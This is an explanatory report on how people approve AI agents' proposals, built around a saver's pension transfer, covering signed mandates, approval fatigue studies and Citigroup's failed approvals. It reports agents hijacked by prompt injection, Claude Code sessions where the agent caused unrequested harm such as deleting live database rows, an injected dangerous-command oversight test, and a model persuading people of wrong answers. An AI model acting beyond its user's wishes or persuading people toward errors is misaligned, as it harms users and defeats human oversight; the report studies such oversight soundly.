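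Suppose the saver agrees to the transfer and the agent then sends her money to a different provider, by mistake or because an attacker controls the agent. Neither a record that she pressed "Transfer" at 6.42pm nor a check of the agent's identity would reveal the change. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the identity firm iProov, is concerned about agents that present a valid login when nobody has verified what the user specifically intended.

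Developers can prevent the swap by tying the saver's approval to the exact request. The approval screen puts the request through a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one digit of the account number produces a different fingerprint. Once the saver has confirmed her identity, her phone signs the fingerprint along with an expiry date and a single-use number. The system that makes the transfer recalculates the fingerprint from the instruction it receives. It blocks the transfer if the fingerprints differ, the date has passed, or someone has already used the single-use number. These checks must run in ordinary software outside the agent, because an agent that can alter the instruction might also skip the checks.

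EU law already requires something similar for online payments. Payment providers must use strong customer authentication, meaning at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint scan. Article 5, in the chapter *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, also requires them to show the payer the amount and the payee, and to generate a code that becomes invalid if either one changes. The UK counterpart, the FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*, opens with the same requirements.

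The European Banking Authority has explained that providers may generate the code at any stage before the payer's final authorisation, but must protect the information on her screen throughout. Otherwise, malicious software could show her £50 while she authorised £5,000.

One approval can also cover many payments. The code must then match the total and every payee, and the EBA expects the payer to be able to check the list. If a pension scheme approved its monthly payments to 50,000 pensioners this way, an agent could not add a payee after the approval, but it could still add one before, and few approvers would find it.

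The EU rule probably would not apply to a transfer between pension schemes, because it covers payments made from bank and similar accounts. The code it requires also covers only the amount and the recipient, so the bank cannot tell from a valid code what the payer receives or gives up in return.

### Google's signed mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, also fixes what the payer is buying. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, uses signed permissions called mandates. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the firms that process it. For a finished purchase, both contain a digital fingerprint of the basket the merchant signed, so an attacker cannot reuse the payment for a different basket.

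The user approves a mandate on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary software, not an AI model. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* classes every agent, including the shopping agent, as a potential attacker. It treats as infeasible the prevention of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in material an agent reads take control of the agent.

AP2 lets the user approve a finished purchase or give an instruction in advance.

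| | Approving a purchase | Approving an instruction in advance |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | The final basket and price | Limits on items, merchants, price and dates |
| Who signs the final purchase | The user | The agent, with its own digital key |
| What the merchant and payment firms check | The purchase matches what she signed | The purchase falls within her limits |
| A pension equivalent | "Move my pot to this fund at this provider" | "Move my pot to any provider that charges under 0.5%" |

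In the documentation's example of an advance instruction, a user gives an agent one hour to buy one pair of limited-edition shoes from one merchant for up to $200. The agent buys them for $199. Before the user leaves, the agent must repeat back what it thinks she wants. A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet her conditions can bring her back to confirm. For repeated purchases, she can set a budget, and the payment firms must check each new payment against the running total.

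An advance instruction is riskier for a pension than for shoes. The shoe buyer knows what she will get and can lose at most $200. If the saver approves any provider that charges under 0.5%, the agent can follow her instruction and still give up her guarantee, because she didn't think to rule that out. AP2 allows for a manipulated agent buying badly and relies on the limits to cap the damage, but the saver's limit would be her whole pot. She could require her old scheme to confirm first that there is no guarantee, but she would have to know that such guarantees exist.

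The protocol also leaves the user dependent on the agent and its provider. The agent writes the mandate, so a trusted screen can display it accurately and still not show what the agent left out. One company may supply both the agent and the screen, and in one version its key signs in place of the user's. Payment firms may reject an agent's attempt to use one advance approval for several overlapping purchases, but the protocol doesn't require them to.

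AP2 is at an early stage. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced version 0.2, which added purchases made while the user is absent, and the protocol's donation to FIDO, an industry association that develops open standards. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* dates this to 28 April 2026 and reports that a FIDO working group will develop AP2 further. In July, Lumar (2026), a company that assesses whether websites are ready for AI agents, found early pilots but no verified production use by a third party. The documentation still showed version 0.2 in late August.

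Several other standards compete with AP2. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) describes an effort to connect the three firms' systems, and *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) predicts that there will probably be no single winner. Biometric Update reports that EMVCo, the technical body behind card-payment specifications, has published its own framework for communicating what a customer intended. AP2 was designed first for card payments, with bank transfers to follow. Pension firms can borrow its design, but the saver can't yet use AP2 to move her pension pot.

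### When the plan changes after the approval

Even a precise approval can go out of date. Banks gave the EBA the example of online groceries. A shop may weigh the food and replace missing items at 4am, when the customer is asleep, so the final bill differs from the amount she approved. The European Banking Federation argued that she shouldn't have to authenticate again if she had agreed to some variation and the increase was within her reasonable expectations. The EBA accepted this only if the final amount is equal to or below the amount she approved. If it is higher, the bank must authenticate her again or decline the payment. If the parties knew the exact price at the start, the final amount must match it.

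The saver cannot approve an exact sum, because the value of her pot changes daily. The agent needn't ask again if the pot falls from £200,000 to £190,000 before the sale, since she would have lost that money without the transfer too. But it should ask again if the terms get worse for her, or if the recipient or the investment changes.

| What changes after she agrees | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
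| Markets move the value of her pot within a stated range | Continue |
| The new provider cuts its charge to 0.40% | Continue and tell her |
| The new provider raises its charge to 0.50% | Ask again |
| The agent finds a cheaper fund or provider | Ask again |
| Her old scheme reports another guarantee | Cancel the approval and send a new request |
| The approval expires before the transfer starts | Ask again |

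An expiry date on the approval limits how much the facts can change before the agent acts. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task. An hour may be enough to buy shoes, but a pension transfer takes weeks, so the saver's approval needs one deadline for starting the transfer and another for completing it. If the starting deadline is too late, the agent may act on charges and annuity rates that are no longer available, but if it is too early, the saver will get repeated requests to approve the same transfer.

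Trustees should also make clear whether they are approving an amount or a result. Suppose their £2 billion fund holds £1.2 billion in shares, or 60%, and they approve the sale of £200 million to bring the share holding down to 50%. If share prices fall by 10% before the sale and nothing else changes, the fund has £1.08 billion in shares out of £1.88 billion. Selling £200 million would then leave 46.8% in shares, whereas selling £140 million would leave 50%. The trustees might prefer not to sell at all after such a fall. Their approval should therefore set a target, a maximum sale and a price drop beyond which the agent must return for a new decision.

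A renewed request should begin with what has changed, because an approver who sees nearly the same screen twice may assume she has already read it.

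## Why people approve without checking

A clear request protects the saver only if she reads it and is prepared to refuse. People often meet neither condition when they approve, for at least four reasons. They may have seen similar prompts so often that they no longer read them. They may read the prompt but trust the machine over evidence that contradicts it. They may expect to find nothing because errors are rare. Or they may lack the time, skill or authority to say no.

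People often call all of this "fatigue", but the causes work differently, and a measure that helps with one may do nothing for another.

| Cause | What the approver does | Pension example | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Stops looking at a familiar prompt | An administrator accepts her 40th "stop this pension" screen of the week on sight | More errors get through as prompts accumulate, and fewer after a break |
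| Automation bias | Looks, but sides with the machine | A trustee sees that the actuary's figure contradicts the agent's and uses the agent's | It can happen on the very first request |
| Rarity of errors | Looks, but expects to find nothing | A reviewer who has seen 500 correct cases skims the next one | She misses a larger share of errors as the agent improves |
| Lack of time, skill or authority | Cannot check, or cannot refuse | An employee needs her manager's permission to reject a recommendation | Errors get through even when she has doubts |

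A person may approve without checking for several reasons at once. A firm cannot identify those reasons if it knows only how many proposals its staff approved.

### How programmers answer an agent's requests

Programmers answer approval requests from AI agents every day, so their habits give an early idea of what could happen in finance. Anthropic's Claude Code is an agent that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. When users review its actions manually, it asks before it runs a command or changes a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. The company's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

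Most of the prompts were probably for harmless commands, so a careful reviewer would have approved most of them too. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, thirteen times the rejection rate for single commands. A plan describes a whole piece of work, and a user can have an opinion about it without reading code. The 39% shows that users don't approve everything an agent proposes, but it doesn't prove that they catch more errors in plans, because they may reject a plan only because they wanted something different. The saver's pension transfer is closer to a plan than to a single command, which is mildly encouraging.

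Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. About 62% had either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A pension app that asks too often could similarly lead a saver to grant it a broad standing mandate to stop the questions.

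### A dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic also ran a controlled study, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with those of its automated checker, an AI model that decides whether to allow each action.

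The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the checker stopped 937 (89.0%). Only the checker stopped the command in 800 cases, and only a tester did in six.

| | Checker stopped it | Checker let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the checker could block a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the checker would have caught alone, but 76 points more than the person would have.

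The testers also stopped few of the 116 commands that the checker missed. If people and the checker had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have stopped about 16. They stopped six, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The commands that the checker missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too. A human reviewer adds most when she has knowledge that the machine lacks, and these testers had no such knowledge.

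Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. The later figure is only slightly above the 3% of ordinary prompts that Claude Code's users reject, although those are different people doing different work. Habituation could explain the decline, but so could tiredness or a reasonable belief, after dozens of harmless commands, that the next one would also be harmless. Anthropic does not say how many testers got past 50 prompts.

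A catch rate this low would undermine the saver's approval step. Under the earlier assumptions about her £200,000 transfer, asking her was worthwhile only if she caught at least 19.75% of wrong proposals. At 13.6%, her review prevents an expected loss of £109 (2% × 13.6% × £40,000) but costs £158 in delay, effort and wrongly refused transfers, so asking makes her £49 worse off. That calculation assumes she refuses 5% of sound proposals. Someone who approves out of habit would refuse hardly any sound proposals, and if the saver refused none, asking would be worth £49. Both results are far below the £322 that an attentive review was worth.

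The 13.6% may not apply to pensions, and savers could do better or worse than the study's testers. Anthropic published the study to support a change to its own product, and the work was coding, not finance. The testers also had no stake in the result, because a disaster in a test environment would not have harmed them. The maze experiment suggested that people weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain, and a woman moving £200,000 of her own money has a strong reason to check. But the testers were professionals looking at clearly dangerous commands, whereas a layperson may not notice the loss of an annuity guarantee.

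Some evidence from real work suggests that having a stake in the outcome isn't enough to make people check carefully. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each one. Of the sessions in which people approved actions manually, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as the deletion of rows from a live database. The figure for sessions with the automated checker was 2.4%. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and the sample included only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data. Still, some users allowed serious damage even though their own projects were at risk.

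Anthropic reports that in a test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the checker missed 17%. The company says the checker does not replace careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and the August article repeats the advice to review such changes yourself. But the testers' results show that it is hard to get careful review from someone who has just answered 50 routine prompts.

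### Habituation

Habituation is the involuntary fading of attention to a prompt that someone has seen many times. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with each repeat.

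Some of the same researchers then followed the effect over five consecutive days. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned 15 people each day and tracked their eye movements. The average number of points where a person's gaze settled fell from 9.1 per image on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the overall decline.

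People may look less at a warning but still heed it, so Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment. They built an app store and asked 102 students to download and rate three apps on their own phones each weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app wanted. The students were supposed to refuse any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as charging their credit card or deleting their photos, and all had passed a quiz identifying these permissions. When the warning always looked the same, the share of risky apps that students refused fell from 87% to 55%. When its appearance kept changing, the share fell only to 76%.

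The students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday on average, so habituation can occur even when prompts are infrequent. More than a third of the 7,248 warnings were for risky apps, so the decline cannot be explained by risky apps being rare. Students who saw changing warnings refused more of the risky apps than the other group, although both groups had accepted warnings without anything bad happening. This suggests that the decline was partly habituation, and not just students learning from experience that accepting was safe. Refusals also became more likely after a day or more without warnings, although the statistical evidence for this recovery was weaker.

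Repetition can also stop people from noticing that a request has changed. In an experiment that Vance and colleagues review, people saw the same message many times in quick succession before its text changed, and only 14% noticed immediately. In a follow-up, showing the message more often cut the proportion who noticed by about two-thirds. Another study found that people remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk was different.

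An employee who reviews all 2,000 of an administrator's suspected deaths each year sees about eight each working day, more than the students saw. The saver makes too few transfers to get used to requests for them. But if her app also uses the same "Accept" button to confirm every £20 movement between accounts, she may be used to the screen long before it shows her a transfer. A trustee board that meets four times a year is less exposed to habituation than the employee or the saver, unless every paper it receives has the same layout and ends with a recommendation to approve.

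### Automation bias

People can read a recommendation in full and still approve it when it is wrong. In a 2010 review of research on pilots and other operators of automated systems, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that people with an imperfect decision aid overlook problems it fails to flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. Both experts and beginners made these mistakes, and training or instructions did not prevent them. People also monitored automation less well when other tasks competed for their attention, as happens in most offices.

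Most of that research predates systems that can argue for their answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested one that could. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, which in most conditions was the language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer. It was right on all of the first four questions for some participants and wrong on all four for others. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The table gives the share who switched to the model's answer on the fifth question.

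| Fifth question | Feedback | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant was sure about, and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant was sure about, and right | No | 38% | 48% |

People who received feedback learned to discount a model that kept making mistakes, though not completely. Four wrong answers in a row did not reduce trust in the model when people received no feedback. The ten-point gap in the last row could easily be chance. The researchers had expected people to trust the model only after it proved reliable, but trust was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

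Pension decisions resemble the rows without feedback, and Jones and colleagues mention financial advice as a case where feedback may come late. The saver could have approved hundreds of the same agent's other suggestions before she discovered that she had lost a guarantee.

Participants without feedback had some awareness of the adviser's errors. Rating how often the adviser had been wrong on a seven-point scale, they gave the model that was always wrong an average of 4.0 and the model that was always right 3.0. But on the final question they followed both about equally often, even though their instructions had warned them that the adviser might not always be correct and told them to think critically. Their awareness did not lead them to reject the wrong advice more often, which is discouraging for the EU AI Act's approach to automation bias.

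The form of the advice also mattered. When participants could converse with the model, 42% abandoned an answer they were sure about, compared with 17% when they saw only a one-line message stating the model's answer. Letting the saver question her agent about its proposal may therefore make her more likely to accept a bad one.

Most of the participants were psychology students with little at stake, and the model was allowed to lie to them. A pension agent's mistakes will usually be unintentional. They may be easier to spot, or they may come with equally convincing arguments. Knowledge also seemed to help. In the first conversation, about a question the participant felt sure of, the model persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong.

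*Confirmation bias* (2025), which used an older model, likewise found that people moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong, but it found no evidence that people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone. Anthropic's testers also added little once the checker had run. In both cases people could tell good from bad to some extent, but not well enough to improve much on the machine.

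### When errors are rare

A rested, sceptical reviewer can still miss an error because she hasn't seen one for weeks. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this effect by having people search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to screening airport baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. Later experiments found that some misses were hasty answers, which people corrected if they had the chance.

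The error rate in pension proposals should be closer to 1% than to 50%. Reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer, so making an agent more accurate can make its reviewer less effective. Suppose, with invented figures, that an administrator's agent makes 10,000 proposals a year and gets 2% of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors stops 120 and lets 80 through. The supplier then improves the agent so that only 0.2% are wrong, and the reviewer, who now sees an error once in 500 cases, catches 30%. She stops six and lets 14 through. Members are much better off than before, but the administrator is now paying someone to read about 1,700 proposals for each error she stops. It is understandable that she is less attentive when errors are so rare, but one of the 14 she misses may be irreversible.

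The same problem arises when a warning system raises many false alarms, because few of the warnings then signal real danger. Hospitals have dealt with this for decades. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a research review, covers 48 studies that examined alerts, and in 30 of them the effects were mostly negative. Frequent, imprecise alarms made staff less responsive, even to alarms that could mean a patient was getting worse, and some staff switched the alarms off.

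Doctors also dismiss most of the warnings they get when they prescribe. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 warnings that two drugs might interact badly, and it cites other studies with rates from 58% to 96%. Overriding an alert can be the right decision, because these systems produce many clinically inappropriate alerts. But overriding can become a habit, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), so that doctors also overlook the alerts that could prevent harm.

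High override rates are not inevitable, however. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* looked at warnings that appear only when a patient's genes affect how the body handles certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings (37%). The rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology, where doctors may know these drugs, and their patients' histories with them, much better. In Saudi Arabia, *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* found that doctors overrode 22% to 29% of medication alerts in a sample of 46,212, depending on the type of visit. These comparisons cannot show why the rates differ, since the alerts, staff and hospitals also differ. But they fit the idea that people take warnings more seriously when the warnings are usually relevant. Reviewers would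 learn to take escalations less seriously if a pension agent escalated nearly every sound transfer.

### Too little time, skill or authority to refuse

Some people approve a proposal they would have rejected if they had been able to check it. An employee who has to clear 400 proposals in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each. If it takes five minutes to open a member's file and compare it with a death notice, she can properly review only 84. She can then miss her target or approve the other 316 without checking them, and her manager may notice only if she misses the target.

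Overload of this kind is easy to confuse with habituation. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) treat them as separate hypotheses. The overload hypothesis is that clinicians ignore alerts because they have too much complex work and must work to tell useful alerts from useless ones. The habituation hypothesis is that clinicians become less responsive to an alert after seeing it repeatedly. A pension administrator could tell the two apart by halving a reviewer's caseload without changing the screen. If the reviewer then caught more errors in batches of the same length as before, workload was at least part of the problem.

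Doctors' stated reasons for overriding alerts suggest that many had read them. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared. Most often they said they would measure the blood pressure again, review the patient's chart or discuss the matter with the patient. Some commented that the decision belonged to another doctor. A few of these reasons may have been excuses, but a doctor who doubts the reading and has a colleague treating the patient's kidney disease has grounds not to act immediately. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), based on interviews, also links fatigue to time pressure, information overload and alerts that don't suit the person's role. Staff quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's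 chart for another purpose.

Approvers find it harder to notice their own lack of skill. The saver may read a request twice and see nothing wrong with it because she has never heard of a guaranteed annuity rate. A lay trustee may follow the argument for the £200 million switch but be unable to judge whether its assumptions about bond yields are reasonable. More time would not help either of them much unless they used it to ask someone else.

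Reviewers may be reluctant to reject a proposal even when they have the formal authority to do so. A junior analyst is unlikely to reject the agent's switch if the chief investment officer has already praised the idea. Extra work can also discourage refusal. If approval takes one click but refusal requires a written explanation, a tired reviewer has a reason to approve regardless of the proposal's merits. An organisation could meet the ICO's expectations about authority on paper while making refusal slow and unpopular.

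### Following and rejecting financial advice from AI

People may treat advice about their own money differently from coding prompts or physics questions. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports that around half of respondents in its own survey and in industry surveys had used language models for personal financial advice. Accepting that advice is often sensible, since the paper also finds that following it would bring most respondents closer to what economists broadly recommend: larger savings buffers, more diversified funds and fewer shares as they get older.

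*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the saver's situation. In spring 2024 the researchers recruited 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55 who had defined contribution pensions at work. Each participant divided an imaginary pension pot among eleven investment products, saw a recommendation from an AI system and could then revise the choice. Two OpenAI models had each produced one recommendation from the same product information, one cautious and one aggressive, and each participant received one of the two at random.

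About 81% of participants changed their portfolio after seeing the advice. Of those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, going about halfway on average. Participants' final portfolios reflected about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. A short explanation of the AI's reasoning had no detectable effect.

Participants only partly followed the recommendations, but the effects were still large. The aggressive recommendation put 40 percentage points more of the pot into high-risk products than the cautious one did, and participants who received it ended up with almost 14 points more in those products. On the saver's £200,000, that would be about £27,000 more at high risk because of which model answered. The extra risk raised the expected return but did not detectably improve return relative to risk.

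Some participants resisted the AI's advice because they were too confident in their own judgement, which suggests that people can reject good advice as uncritically as they accept bad advice. Asked afterwards, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's. Only 3% were right. Those who were mistaken had moved their portfolios about 14% of the way to the AI's recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. Choi, Kim and colleagues point out that some may have formed the belief later, to justify ignoring the advice.

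The wording of advice can matter more than its stated source. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), 285 US adults judged advice on eight financial decisions. The researchers kept each recommendation the same but varied its style (AI, expert or online community) and, separately, the label naming its source. Style had more effect than the label on how people viewed the message and how safe they thought it was to follow. People preferred the expert style even without a label. The study measured what people said they would rely on, not what they did. A language model can write in any of these styles, so the saver can't tell from an expert tone whether anyone checked for a guarantee.

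An older line of research found the opposite of automation bias. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make forecasts and seeing some of its mistakes. Many preferred a human forecaster even when the algorithm was more accurate. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. If it were the dominant reaction to financial agents, the main problem with an approval step would be that approvers refused too many sound proposals.

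The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Dietvorst's participants lost confidence after they saw the algorithm make mistakes, and so did the people in Jones's experiments who received feedback. Where errors stay hidden for years, as they can in pensions, people have less reason to become averse. Aversion may also have more effect on whether people adopt an agent than on how they treat it afterwards. Many adults in Yonder's survey said they would never let an AI act on its own, but the people who answer an agent's approval requests are the ones who chose to use it. Later work cited by Choi, Kim and colleagues found that people resist algorithms less when they keep some control over the final decision. An approval step gives them that control, so it could make them more comfortable with an agent without making them better at checking it.

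None of these experiments put a mistake into a pension proposal and counted how many savers stopped it. The Korean participants risked a bonus of less than £20 on an imaginary pot, and neither recommendation was a mistake comparable to a transfer that loses a guarantee. They could also choose any mix they liked, whereas a saver's screen may offer only "Transfer" and "Keep my pension where it is". The experiment doesn't show which of these a saver would choose if she would otherwise have followed the recommendation only half way.

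The experiments also don't cover the long intervals between pension decisions. Anthropic's testers answered dozens of prompts in a session and the students in the app-store experiment saw several a day, whereas a saver might approve one transfer and then nothing comparable for ten years. She should be less habituated to approving, but she should also retain less of any skill she gained the first time. The experiments tested people who decided alone. Trustees can question one another, which might expose a weak proposal, but each may also assume that someone else has read the appendix. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as in individuals.

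## Two approvals that failed at Citigroup

Staff at the US bank Citigroup have twice approved enormous transactions that nobody at the bank wanted. In August 2020, three people approved a payment of about $900m to lenders who should have received only interest. In May 2022, a trader who meant to sell $58m of shares approved orders worth $196bn. Neither case involved an AI agent, but investigators reconstructed what people handling real money saw and clicked. Such detail is rare outside a laboratory.

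### The trade of 2 May 2022

Two UK regulators investigated the trade, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks. Each set out its findings in its own *Final Notice* (2024).

The trader worked on a London desk that sells clients products whose value follows a share index, then trades the underlying shares to offset the bank's risk. On the morning of 2 May, a UK bank holiday, the bank received a request to sell futures on a world share index. The trader planned to begin offsetting the risk by selling a $58m basket of European shares. A spreadsheet tool for building baskets was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the order system.

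The system had one field for the dollar value of a basket and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created 349 share orders totalling $444bn.

The trader then checked a field that normally showed the basket's value, calculated as the number of units times the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader took this for the expected number and carried on without checking other fields on the same screen that gave the correct total.

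At 8.56am a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks, which the trader could not override, and the rest were soft blocks. The hard blocks applied to any single order above $2bn or 200 million shares. They cancelled 58 orders worth $248bn. (Some orders presumably broke both limits, which would explain why there were more warnings than cancelled orders.)

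Most of the soft blocks were for orders above $50m or large compared with normal trading in that share. A $58m basket spread over 349 shares averages about $166,000 per share, so even one warning about a $50m order was strong evidence of a mistake. A soft block also applied to any basket above $100m, but its warning was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing price data, contained only a notice that the basket's value could not be found.

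The pop-up offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader chose to override without scrolling through the list. The trader then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", which showed 291 remaining orders with a total value of about $196bn. That was more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

| Stage | What happened | Value that could still be sold |
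|---|---|---|
| Order entry | The system created 349 orders | $444bn |
| First pop-up | Hard blocks cancelled 58 orders | $196bn |
| Arrival at the trading system | The system rejected seven orders because of missing data or closed markets | $189bn |
| During trading | Automatic controls suspended 242 orders | $24.6bn |
| 9.10am | The trader cancelled what was left, after sales of $1.4bn | None |

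Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value, including $255bn before trading began, while the trader's checks before trading stopped none. The trading algorithm also limited the damage because it was designed to spread the sales over the day. Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and the bank lost $48m.

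### Fourteen minutes of missed alerts

Two teams could have noticed the trade while it was under way. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 8.48am, eight minutes before the pop-up. The covering desk mainly dealt with orders from outside clients. Within seconds of the trader's approval, it received 284 alerts, each for an order above $25m. The PRA points out that the monitoring system showed they all came from one trader on one desk. Nobody escalated them. As prices fell, staff on the covering desk rang other trading desks and searched the news for the cause.

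The second team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 9.31am, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and got no reply. It followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake, partly by luck. At 9.07am the trader opened a separate risk system to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The trader expected a position of plus $1.075bn but saw minus $800m, and the negative figure was growing quickly. The trader then needed several attempts to cancel the basket.

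Unlike the value field, which had only returned the number the trader had typed with a minus sign in front, the risk system showed what the bank had actually sold.

### What the regulators blamed

The FCA fined Citigroup's London trading company £27.8m and the PRA fined it £33.9m, both after a 30% discount for settling. The German regulator, BaFin, then fined a sister company almost €13m for inadequate trading controls (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). Banking Dive links that fine to the same trade and quotes Citigroup describing the trade as "an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes".

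The regulators agreed that the trader had made the initial mistake, but mostly blamed the bank's controls. Both emphasised the lack of a hard block on a basket's total value. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4bn. The London company introduced the same limit 11 days after the trade.

The FCA criticised the pop-up for combining every type of warning in one list and letting traders dismiss the soft blocks without reading them. It also found that some limits were too loose. The bank later cut the $2bn limit on a single order to $250m. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far, but staff had raised the trigger from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and nobody had reviewed it since.

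The PRA examined the bank's controls over four years and found that it had missed earlier warnings. In August 2020, internal auditors reported that managers were not monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate, including in the order system used for the 2022 trade. That November, a trader on the same desk closed a price-limit pop-up that turned out to matter, and explained that traders saw it frequently. *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the screen's design may have trained traders to dismiss warnings. The 2020 incident makes that plausible, though neither regulator established why the trader in 2022 accepted a final total of $196bn.

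The PRA also criticised the bank for testing each system separately and never following a trade through all of them. A full test with the price feed switched off might have shown that one missing number disabled both the value field and the warning about the basket's total.

### The Revlon payment of August 2020

Citibank, part of the same group, administered a $1.8bn loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them to the lenders. The loan was not due until 2023. In August 2020, some lenders were exchanging their share of it for a new loan, and Revlon decided to pay every lender the interest that had built up.

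The facts come from the Second Circuit's 2022 appeal ruling in *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP*, which largely repeats the trial judge's account. The easiest, and perhaps only, way to make the payment in Citibank's loan software was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to direct the principal, about $894m, to an internal "wash account" so that it never left the bank. Even a correct entry therefore looked like a full repayment, apart from a few settings.

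Citibank called its approval procedure "six-eye" because three people had to review each transaction. An employee of the outsourcing company Wipro entered the payment, a Wipro manager checked it, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. All three understood that the principal should stay inside the bank.

The software sent money to outside parties unless the user suppressed the payment. To hold back the principal, staff had to set three fields to the wash account. They changed only the one labelled "principal", and all three reviewers believed this was enough. Before the final step, a warning said that money would leave the bank, but it didn't give an amount. The same warning would have appeared with the correct settings, because the interest was supposed to leave.

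Citibank sent the lenders the entire principal from its own funds and discovered the error the next day. Lenders who had received about $385m agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but others, who had received more than $500m in total, refused. They had good reason to want to keep the money, because Revlon seemed deeply insolvent and its debt was trading at 20% to 30% of face value.

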